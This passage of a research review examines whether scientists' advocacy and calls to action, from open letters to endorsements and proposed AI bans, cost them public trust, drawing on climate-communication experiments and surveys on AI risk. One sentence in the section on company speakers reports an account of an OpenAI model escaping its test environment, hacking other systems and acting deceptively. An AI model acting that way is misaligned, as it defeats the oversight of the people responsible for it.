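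In Scientific American's *New Activism by Scientists Can Lead to Partisan Backlash* (2020), Motta reports a sample of 350 people and an 11 per cent increase in the gap between the two groups. The study had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the march, so other political news could have contributed to the increase. But participants were reacting to real news coverage of a real event, which an invented newspaper article can't reproduce. The march also created an organisation that continued to campaign, and Motta thinks the benefits of such action may outweigh the drawbacks.

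### How much reaches colleagues?

In Thürmer and colleagues' second survey, trust in the activist's field also fell, by d = 0.25, about 40 per cent as much as the activist's perceived expertise. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters rated American scientists in general 0.13 standard deviations lower on being informed and 0.16 lower on being impartial, declines between 15 and 25 per cent as large as those for Nature.

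Dablander and colleagues found no such effect. Participants' answers about trust in environmental scientists were 38 times as probable if Fraser's role made no difference as if it did. This result is more informative than the one about Fraser himself because the comparison included the protest with no scientist involved. Again, Republicans did not react differently from Democrats.

The results may differ partly because the researchers defined the field more broadly in some studies than in others. Dablander and colleagues asked about environmental scientists in general, a large group that included Fraser. Thürmer and colleagues asked about scientists who study how energy use, or consumer products, affect greenhouse gas emissions. Few participants would have known of anyone in that field except the person they had just read about. They also answered immediately after rating that person, which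 probably encouraged them to connect the person with the field. Zhang suggests that the result for Nature may not apply to less prominent journals, because people may treat Nature as representative of science as a whole.

Research on AI catastrophe is closer to the narrow case. The field is small, and most people who have heard of it could probably name only one or two of its members. If one of the best-known researchers were arrested or endorsed a candidate, people would have few others to judge the field by. Each colleague might lose only a little public trust, but all of them would lose some, including those who had advised against the action.

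### Is there a ladder of rising cost?

Zhang thinks the evidence fits Donner's continuum, on which stronger advocacy brings greater professional risk. Policy recommendations did little damage in most experiments, while an endorsement, which asks people to vote a certain way, did a great deal.

| Study | Conduct | Comparison | Trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thürmer and colleagues, first survey | Rallies and letters to politicians | Scientist who communicates research | d = −0.15 (competence) |
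| Thürmer and colleagues, second survey | Arrest at a blockade | Scientist who teaches | d = −0.63 (expertise) |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joining a protest | Endorsing the same protest | No clear change |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Strong political posts | Politically neutral profile | −11% (Democratic), −39% (Republican) |
| Zhang | Journal endorses Biden | Journal announces a new design | −0.85 (Trump supporters), +0.11 (Biden supporters) |

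Stronger forms of advocacy do not always bring a larger penalty. Wilson lost more by recommending compulsory flu shots (d = −0.27) than the activist lost by attending rallies, although activism is supposed to be the stronger form. What a speaker asks for can evidently matter more than how publicly they ask for it. The only direct comparisons within protest found no clear increase in the penalty for joining instead of endorsing, or for arrests instead of a legal march. Partisan posts are the only case in which a single experiment varied the strength of the conduct and found that the penalty rose with it.

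The studies also differ in who was speaking. Pielke argues that a journal or academy exists to serve the whole public and loses more by taking sides than an individual scientist does. Zhang's result for Nature may therefore overstate how much trust one researcher would lose by making an endorsement. Studies of disruptive protest also often reach different conclusions when they use different methods, as *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* notes.

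How clearly conduct shows a particular viewer that the speaker is on the other side may predict lost trust better than the form of the conduct does. That would explain why endorsements and party posts reduce trust so much among opponents and so little among allies, and why a march with almost no Republicans in it divided opinion. It explains the arrest less well, because even self-described activists gave the arrested scientist lower ratings. Breaking the law may itself lower ratings, unless the flattering description of the teacher produced that difference.

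One experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly vary whether viewers learn that the same AI presenter only explains the risk, recommends a law, signs a letter, attends a march, gets arrested or endorses a candidate. Each viewer would see one version. Detecting a difference of d = 0.15 between any two versions would take about 700 people per version, or roughly 4,200 in all. Checking for a loss that small among Republicans and Democrats separately would take twice as many.

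### A letter, a march or a candidate

Until someone runs that experiment, estimates for AI researchers have to rely on studies of climate scientists and journals. Signing an open letter is closest to recommending a policy, so its effect on trust in the signatory will probably fall between a small gain and a loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation, depending mostly on what the letter demands.

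Letters can do more harm to institutions. Pielke recounts an interview with Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s. About 60 per cent of the Academy's members had signed a petition against Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. Press believed that politicians would then dismiss any Academy report on the plan, however balanced the committee, and the Academy never produced one. This is one man's explanation, given some twenty years later, but the same could happen in AI. If most of the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* signed a call for a ban, a government that opposed the ban would have an easy reason to ignore the report.

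Joining a legal march outside an AI company would probably reduce trust in a researcher about as much as the rallies reduced trust in the activist in Thürmer and colleagues' study (a d of around 0.15 or less). The loss could be larger if the crowd or its placards made the march look like one party's event. Blocking the entrance and getting arrested might reduce trust several times as much, though the two main studies have conflicting findings on this.

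Backing a candidate is the riskiest of the three for anyone who needs people in both parties to believe them. Trust among the opponent's supporters could fall by more than half a standard deviation, while trust among the candidate's own supporters would rise little and few people would change their vote. An endorsement may hurt trust in AI researchers more than trust in climate scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists*, which used a panel survey of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists but in a less politicised way. Many viewers therefore don't yet assume that an AI researcher belongs to either party. In Zhang's experiment, an endorsement did the most damage among people who hadn't expected one.

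## Can dislike of a remedy make people doubt the danger?

A viewer who dislikes the law a presenter recommends may trust the presenter less and may also start to doubt that the danger exists. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested for this doubt in four studies. The doubt looks like a mistake in reasoning, since the chance that AI escapes human control doesn't depend on how unpleasant prevention would be.

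In the best-known of the four studies, Republicans and Democrats read a forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read that the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others that it was the free market, which would produce new green technology. Only 22 per cent of the Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

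That gap is very large for this kind of research, roughly a d of 0.7. But it compares two remedies, so we can't tell whether the tax created doubt or the technology removed it. A campaigner deciding whether to include a request at all would need to know which happened.

Democrats may have been unaffected because neither remedy offended them. Campbell and Kay's study of crime supports this explanation. They asked people how common violent home break-ins were, and presented either looser or tighter gun laws as the remedy. This time, supporters of gun control, the more liberal position, played down the problem when the remedy was looser gun laws.

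Readers' doubt may come from distrust of the source as well as from motivated disbelief. A Republican who reads about a carbon tax may suspect that people who already wanted the tax produced the forecast, and that suspicion can be reasonable. Campbell and Kay claim only that solution aversion may explain part of Republicans' scepticism about environmental science.

### A much larger test

Twelve years later, Campbell and Kay were among the many co-authors of a much larger study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The team first ran five replications of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that they were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased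 donations to environmental causes.

The effects differed little between the parties. This fits poorly with solution aversion, which implies that a remedy conservatives like should affect conservatives more. If participants were divided equally among ten messages and a control group, and about half came from each party, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a party difference of about d = 0.23 for any one message and would almost certainly have detected one of 0.7.

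This doesn't refute the original finding. The presence of Campbell and Kay suggests that one of the ten messages came from their work, but even if it did, the megastudy would show only whether a welcome remedy raises belief, not whether an unwelcome one lowers it, which is the effect that should worry campaigners.

Small effects are normal for messages about climate change. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, summarises research in which messages changed an average of one mind for every 43 people who saw them. It still thinks that free-market policies may help persuade conservatives. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that, in the megastudy, messages about scientific consensus had the strongest influence on belief in warming, and such messages need not mention a remedy.

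### Stricter limits or bigger machines

A demand for a remedy can also divide an audience without changing its average opinion. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues offer a social explanation for this in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. A person's belief about climate change has almost no effect on his safety, but it can damage his standing among friends who believe the opposite, so he has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right.

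Their experiment, published in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, involved about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone read the same invented journal article, which warned that climate risks would last for well over 1,000 years even if all carbon emissions stopped immediately. Before that, each person read one of three news stories:

- scientists responding to the article by calling for stricter limits on emissions
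- scientists responding by calling for investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to counteract warming
- a town board making property developers pay for traffic lights

The traffic-light story was the control, which makes this experiment more useful than Campbell and Kay's for judging the effect of a call to action. On average, neither demand made people significantly more or less inclined to accept the article's evidence than the traffic-light story did.

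Kahan and colleagues also compared people who value hierarchy and individual enterprise with people who value equality and community. In the American sample, the two groups disagreed more about the article after the call for stricter emission limits than after the control story about traffic lights. After the call for geoengineering, they disagreed about as much as after the control story, so geoengineering reduced polarisation only in comparison with the call for emission limits.

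The gap narrowed in a way a campaigner would not quite want, partly because egalitarians, who usually accept climate science, became more doubtful. They found the article less convincing when it discussed geoengineering than when it discussed stricter limits, by 0.20 on a standardised scale. Individualists found the geoengineering version more convincing, by 0.17.

Opinions of the danger changed less than opinions of the article. The gap between the groups in concern about climate change did not vary significantly with the news story. Average concern was slightly higher, by 0.13, after the geoengineering story than after the control story, which counts against the fear that people worry less when they hear of a technical fix.

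The news stories also used different pictures. The emissions story showed smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the geoengineering story showed carbon scrubbers in a mountain wilderness. Readers may have reacted to the imagery of environmental protest rather than the remedy. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the premise of the experiment was wrong because the geoengineering story misrepresented mainstream scientific opinion. If he is right, an accurate story might not have had the same effect.

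A British survey experiment gives solution aversion some further support. In *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (Fairbrother, 2016), a short introduction to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth did not change most people's trust in climate science, but it raised trust among conservatives who had first answered a question about paying taxes on polluting energy. Perhaps the question reminded them of a remedy they disliked, and the introduction then presented an alternative. But this result comes from one subgroup given the questions in one order, and such results are often due to chance.

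### Does hope make bad news believable?

Witte's model of fear implies that people may also reject a danger when nobody offers them a way to deal with it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested a similar idea in 2011 with 97 Berkeley students, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. All the students read a news article that began with the same facts about global warming. Half read an ending about apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one about possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions.

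Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming. The effect was strongest among those who believed that the world is basically just and people get what they deserve. Feinberg and Willer argue that a catastrophe that would harm innocent people threatens this belief, and that denying the catastrophe protects it.

The second experiment had 45 volunteers, recruited through Craigslist. Half unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, to bring the idea of a just world to mind. Everyone then watched campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, scepticism was 29 per cent higher among those who had unscrambled the justice sentences. None of the volunteers saw a version with a solution, so this experiment tested only the proposed mechanism.

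These studies are weak evidence for the common advice to end on hope. An experiment with 45 people in two groups can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.8 or more. Willer and Feinberg later acknowledged the problem. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered and proposed new ones with 6,860 participants. Both men also co-authored the megastudy. Its abstract doesn't name the three strategies that did poorly in replication, so the megastudy isn't clear evidence that this strategy failed, but it gives no reason for new confidence either.

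Describing a solution at the end of an article is also different from asking readers to act on it. The students in Feinberg and Willer's study read that technology could reduce emissions, but nobody asked them to do anything about it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a few sentences about promising research on controlling advanced systems.

### Which AI remedies would people dislike?

Demands about AI vary in how much people would have to give up. Most viewers would lose nothing noticeable from incident reporting, which requires companies to tell a regulator when their systems behave dangerously. Outside testing before release might delay a product. A pause would hold back tools that people hope to use at work or in medicine, and a ban on superintelligence could do so permanently. A treaty adds another reason for dislike, because many people distrust international agreements or doubt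 that rival countries would keep them.

The gun-law result suggests that people on the left would also doubt a danger if they disliked the proposed remedy. For instance, an explainer that proposed putting AI laboratories under military control might make some left-wing viewers less willing to believe in the danger.

Polls from 2025 give a rough idea of how many people would object. Gallup surveyed Americans for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness. It asked them to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if they slow AI development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a British poll for ControlAI, YouGov asked about two specific laws. The Future of Life Institute commissioned an American survey about "superhuman" AI shortly before it published its call for a prohibition.

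| What respondents supported | Country | Support | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | United States | 80% (Democrats 88%, Republicans 79%) | Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Making developers prove that systems are safe before release | Britain | 87% | ControlAI |
| Outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | Britain | 60% | ControlAI |
| No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | United States | 64% | Future of Life Institute |

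The two British figures are the easiest to compare because they come from the same survey. Support was 27 percentage points lower for a ban than for a safety requirement, though a majority still backed the ban. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe with people who would never allow it, so it overstates support for a permanent ban. Of these four results, only Gallup's is broken down by party here, and it concerns a general principle. The nine-point gap between the parties is small for American politics, but they might not be as close on a treaty.

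### What a demand might cost in belief

If solution aversion works for AI as it seemed to for climate change, a demand that most people already like should do little to reduce belief in the risk. A divisive demand should reduce it more, mainly among the people who dislike the demand.

Suppose everyone who dislikes a demand lowers their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and nobody else changes theirs. If 13 per cent of viewers dislike a law on safety testing, the average estimate falls by 1.3 points. If 40 per cent dislike a ban, it falls by 4 points. Now suppose the 60 per cent who like the ban raise their estimates by 5 points each when they hear it proposed. The average then falls by only 1 point, but the gap between the two groups grows by 15 points. Kahan and colleagues' American results look more like this last case.

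Modest demands may also make people doubt the danger. A presenter who warns that AI could kill everyone and then asks only for incident reports may sound as though he doesn't believe his own warning. For viewers who reason that way, a demand for a treaty could make the catastrophe claim more believable. Solution aversion would have the opposite effect, and none of the climate experiments separates the two.

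We can't learn from polls which is stronger. Agreeing with a remedy in a survey takes a few seconds and commits the respondent to nothing, and the question usually comes from a neutral interviewer. In a video, the viewer hears the same remedy from someone who wants something from her. She may like the idea of safety testing and still resent the pitch. Beall and colleagues' flu-shot result shows that an unwelcome proposal can damage a scientist's credibility, but not that it makes anyone less afraid of flu.

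The wording "until it is proven safe" also invites agreement, since few people want to say they would accept an unsafe machine. Respondents who hear nothing about lost medical research or a rival country's progress may change their minds when an opponent brings these up. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for the restrictions they asked about, which is a reason to examine their questions closely but not to dismiss the answers. Opinions may also have changed since 2025 as politicians have taken sides.

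A poll showing that people who oppose a ban are less worried about AI would not prove solution aversion either. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny has good reason to oppose an expensive remedy, so the doubt may have come before the dislike. To find out, researchers could ask people what they think of several AI policies, wait a few weeks, and then show them all the same explainer with a randomly chosen demand or none. If belief in the danger fell only among people who had already disliked the demand they heard, solution aversion would be a likely cause. If it fell about equally whether or not people had disliked the demand, viewers would more probably be reacting to the presenter asking for something at all.

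## What do experiments on AI risk messages show?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding a call to action to an AI risk message changes people's trust in the speaker or their belief in the danger. The closest studies compared different messages about AI or questioned people before and after a single message. Most found that explaining the danger makes people take it more seriously, but hardly any measured trust.

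### Alarm and credibility

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, comes closest to answering this question because it measured credibility as well as belief. (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens human extinction or something similarly final.) The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles explaining how AI could lead to catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. One article covered only the risks, another highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

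The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9 per cent of participants gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, and this seems to have limited its effect on perceived risk. Which article looks more effective therefore depends on whether researchers measure credibility or alarm.

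All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant differences between them. The frightening article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. The hopeful article seems to have increased support for regulation partly by convincing readers that regulation would work, which fits Witte's idea that frightened people look for a response that could succeed.

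The hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk, which is different from asking readers to support a law, so it is weak evidence that mentioning a remedy makes a writer more credible but readers somewhat less alarmed. Readers who learn that people are making progress on a danger also have good reason to worry less about it, whatever they think of the writer.

Johanna used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the texts could explain the differences. Participants also rated the article, not its author. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. If the four groups were equal, each had about 300 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.23. That is too few to reliably detect a loss as small as the one Thürmer and colleagues found for a scientist who attended rallies.

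### Scripts with the demands built in

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 did hear political demands. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes how conservative and liberal Americans in these groups reacted to scripts about AI risk. The script Engagious now recommends starts with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, moves on to catastrophe, and ends with policies. These include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips.

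In the first round, participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" as a concept. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently.

If this holds more widely, modest demands shouldn't cause much solution aversion, since even people who doubt the danger like them. It also means that support for a law is weak evidence that viewers believe the catastrophe claim. A campaigner could collect many signatures for safety testing from people who don't believe AI could cause extinction.

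Engagious had no comparison group that heard about the risks without the policies, and it didn't measure trust in a speaker. Focus groups are also small, and people in them influence one another.

### Which messages make people want to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

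Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them works. One of the six themes has to come last, even if all of them would move people to act. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 per cent of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10 per cent. The extinction message could lose nearly every comparison and still be worth using. Trippenbach and colleagues call extinction messages "ineffective", but their data don't support that claim because no group in their test went without a message.

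With only three messages per theme, a single sentence can also sharply lower a theme's average. One line about an AI therapist did this for mental health, while the other two messages on that theme had good and bad results in about equal measure. People also may not behave as they predict. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own jobs.

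The researchers, who came from a communications agency and two organisations concerned with AI's effects on society, wanted to find out how to mobilise the public. They argue that campaigns should start with familiar harms and use the resulting pressure to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. They say extinction messages are weak partly because people tend to avoid thinking about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

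Participants also weren't asked whom they trusted. Someone may believe a warning about extinction, trust the person giving it, and still be more inclined to sign a petition about their children's safety. People's beliefs about AI risk can also differ greatly from how much they worry about it day to day. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey that Wilson cites, 22 per cent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI.

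### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of extinction warnings fear that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does. If so, an explainer could draw public attention away from other AI researchers even if nobody trusted those researchers less. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' concern in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

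The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

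Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development. They treated the petition as an outcome, so the study can't show how being asked to sign affects trust. Their main article, which focuses on distraction, doesn't report the petition results, but anyone could use the public data to check whether extinction headlines make people more willing to sign.

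### Before and after a message

Simpler studies question the same people before and after they read or watch something. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis surveyed 500 people for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks. After participants read an article or watched a video, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

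The Existential Risk Observatory's next study, *AI x-risk in the news* (April 2023), is more relevant here because one of its seven news items, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time, called for a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI training. Readers' average estimate of the risk rose by 11 percentage points after that article, more than for any other item. Another article in Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4 points. So the call for a shutdown evidently didn't stop readers from becoming more worried. We can't tell whether it helped, because the articles had different authors and arguments and only 50 people saw each one.

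Participants also became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction when they trusted the outlet. More than 80 per cent trusted The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time at least somewhat, and about half became more aware after seeing an item from one of them. For two Fox News items, 55 and 62 per cent trusted the outlet, and about 30 per cent became more aware. This fits Hovland and Weiss's old result about reputable sources, although here the items also differed between outlets.

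All these studies lack a control group. Someone who answers a question, reads about extinction, and then answers the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. Wilson's pilot made guessing even easier by asking people directly whether a text had changed their concern. Of the 100 participants, 79 said they were more concerned, but 20 of the 100 were volunteers from Wilson's friends and family.

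The same problem affects a March 2026 survey at Harvard, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares gave a short talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and the answers of 89 could be matched before and after the event. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, these 89 gave an average of 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after it.

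Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Among those who had heard little about the subject before, 60 per cent raised it and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts react differently, but the specialists whom journalists later ask about a video may not be impressed by it, even if newcomers are.

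The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Anyone who left early in irritation would be missing from the results. Soares, the speaker, co-authored the study, and the survey had no question about whether people trusted him.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

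With so little direct evidence, the climate experiments remain the best guide to how a request affects trust. But the public already views climate scientists differently from AI scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked Americans the same questions about both groups, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher scores are more favourable.

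| Rating | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | −0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | −0.65 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | −0.64 |
| Unbiased in their area | 3.31 | 2.79 | −0.52 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | −0.66 |

People consider AI scientists nearly as competent as climate scientists but much less trustworthy. The gap in trustworthiness, estimated from the sample sizes and margins of error, is a little under half a standard deviation. That is larger than any loss Dr Wilson suffered for recommending a policy.

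We may learn little from these ratings about how the public sees people who warn against AI. Respondents asked about "AI scientists" probably think of the people who build AI, and they gave the lowest score for unintended consequences, which is a complaint about what those people build. A presenter who shares that complaint and asks for a law to restrain the builders may seem to be on the viewer's side. But the same viewer could also distrust everyone connected with the technology, including its critics. To find out, pollsters would have to ask about AI safety researchers separately.

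### A claim that divides experts

Climate scientists who recommend a carbon tax can point to near-unanimous agreement that people are warming the planet, but AI researchers agree less about the risk of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

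A presenter can truthfully tell viewers that half of these researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more. That number is alarming, but it doesn't mean the field expects a catastrophe. A viewer who looks for a second opinion will easily find a qualified researcher who considers the danger remote, and may then see the presenter's demand as one side's position in a scientific dispute.

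Beall and colleagues' experiment presented its flu proposals as having expert support. A presenter could not honestly say the same of a ban on superintelligence, so asking for one could reduce trust more than the climate experiments suggest. The case for safety testing depends less on which researchers are right about the risk, since one who puts it at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can both want more tests.

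*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, offers a partial explanation for the dispute ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. But people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to study it, so their concern may have come before their reading. The finding therefore doesn't give campaigners proof that sceptics are unconcerned because they are uninformed.

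### Speakers from inside the companies

None of the climate experiments had a speaker who made money from the cause of the danger, but some of the most prominent AI warnings come from company leaders. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who calls such warnings "part fundraising" and part "justifying their existence". The article notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. It also quotes Paul Keary, a consultant, who reports that some executives see the warnings as genuine concern.

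In its first round of focus groups, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Participants then stopped dismissing future risks as implausible fearmongering.

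The incident probably helped, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It also compared a warning from company leaders with an event, not with a warning from someone else. A campaigner can still infer that the persuasiveness of a documented incident depends less than that of a warning on the audience's opinion of the speaker.

Americans may trust university researchers more than company leaders on AI safety. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on AI, one in five American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The sources others trusted included international bodies, independent technology journalists, and AI researchers at universities and nonprofits.

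People who have left AI companies fit neither group. Viewers might give them credit for speaking against their own interest, or suspect them of holding a grudge or building a new career as critics. None of these studies tested a former employee as the messenger, and the climate literature has no close equivalent, so we don't know which reaction is more common.

### Weaker party loyalties

Americans' opinions of AI scientists depend much less on politics than their opinions of climate scientists. On Walter and colleagues' combined scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023. The gap for AI scientists was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in views of climate scientists, compared with 2 per cent for AI scientists in 2025.

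Democrats and Republicans also hold similar views of the risk. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025. Among Democrats, 48.7 per cent rated AI's risk to society in the top two categories, compared with 47.0 per cent of Republicans.

In the climate experiments, the audience's existing opinions explained much of its trust in the speaker. Fewer people have a party position to defend on AI than on climate, so a request for an AI law should divide an audience less than a request for a carbon tax. This difference could disappear quickly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Dror Walter says that AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". His latest data come from February 2025, before most of the campaigns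 and bills on which people are now asked to take a position.

A request might reduce trust less for AI than for climate change because party loyalties are weaker, but it might reduce trust more because experts disagree and people doubt company speakers. Nobody has measured these influences well enough to estimate their net effect. Unpopular demands would probably damage trust on AI as they did on climate change, since compulsory flu shots damaged it too. The finding that most recommendations do little harm is less certain for AI, because it comes from studies of independent scientists whose facts few of their colleagues dispute.

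### An experiment to fill the gap

Researchers could measure the effect directly by filming one explainer with three endings of equal length. The presenter would recap the danger in the first, ask viewers to support a law on safety testing in the second, and ask them to support a ban on superintelligence in the third. The introduction would describe the same presenter as a university researcher, a current employee of an AI company, or a former employee of one. Each viewer would see one of the nine resulting versions, chosen at random.

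Straight afterwards, a survey would measure all four outcomes:

- **Speaker:** separate scores for competence, integrity, goodwill and objectivity
- **Field:** trust in other researchers who study AI risk
- **Danger:** the viewer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe
- **Action:** how likely the viewer is to contact a representative or sign a petition

The researchers would repeat the questions some weeks later and only then offer everyone a real petition. Offering it earlier would give viewers of the plain recap a call to action too, which would spoil the comparison.

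The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For d = 0.15, this gives 15.7 ÷ 0.0225, or about 700 people.

| Smallest effect to detect (d) | People per version | People in all nine versions |
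|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 3,500 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 6,300 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 14,100 |

With 700 people per version, 2,100 would see each ending. If the researchers averaged over the three descriptions of the speaker, they could detect an effect of the ending as small as d = 0.09. Within each party, they could detect an effect of about 0.12 if the sample were split evenly between the parties. Testing whether a demand reduces trust in a company employee more than in a university researcher is harder, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a gap of 0.15 between the two drops in trust would take about 1,400 people per version, or 12,600 in all.

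Finding no difference would also be informative at this sample size. If 700 people saw each of two versions and their average ratings were identical, the 95 per cent confidence interval would rule out a loss larger than about d = 0.10.

If 30 per cent of participants don't return for the second survey, the researchers need to start with 1,000 people per version to finish with 700. Wilson paid about $126 for 80 responses that took roughly three minutes each. At that rate, showing the explainer to 9,000 people in a 15-minute session and giving the 6,300 who return a five-minute survey would cost a little under $90,000. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend more than that on its media accelerator in a single month.

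## How have audiences responded to AI safety campaigns?

Reactions to real campaigns are harder to interpret than readers' ratings of Dr Wilson, because nobody randomly splits a campaign's audience into two groups. Their advantage is that the speakers, the demands and the anger are real. News stories often don't distinguish between the different kinds of people who react. The general public mostly hears about campaigns second-hand, if at all. Viewers of a particular explainer chose to watch it, and many already liked the presenter. Political opponents have their own reasons to object, and a few dozen of them can make a lot of noise.

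### Is the public more worried?

In the year and a half after the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction, Americans seem to have become less worried that AI would end the human race. In April 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 American adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned about this. YouGov (2023) put the figure at 43 per cent that November, and by December 2024 it was 36 per cent on a similar question, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

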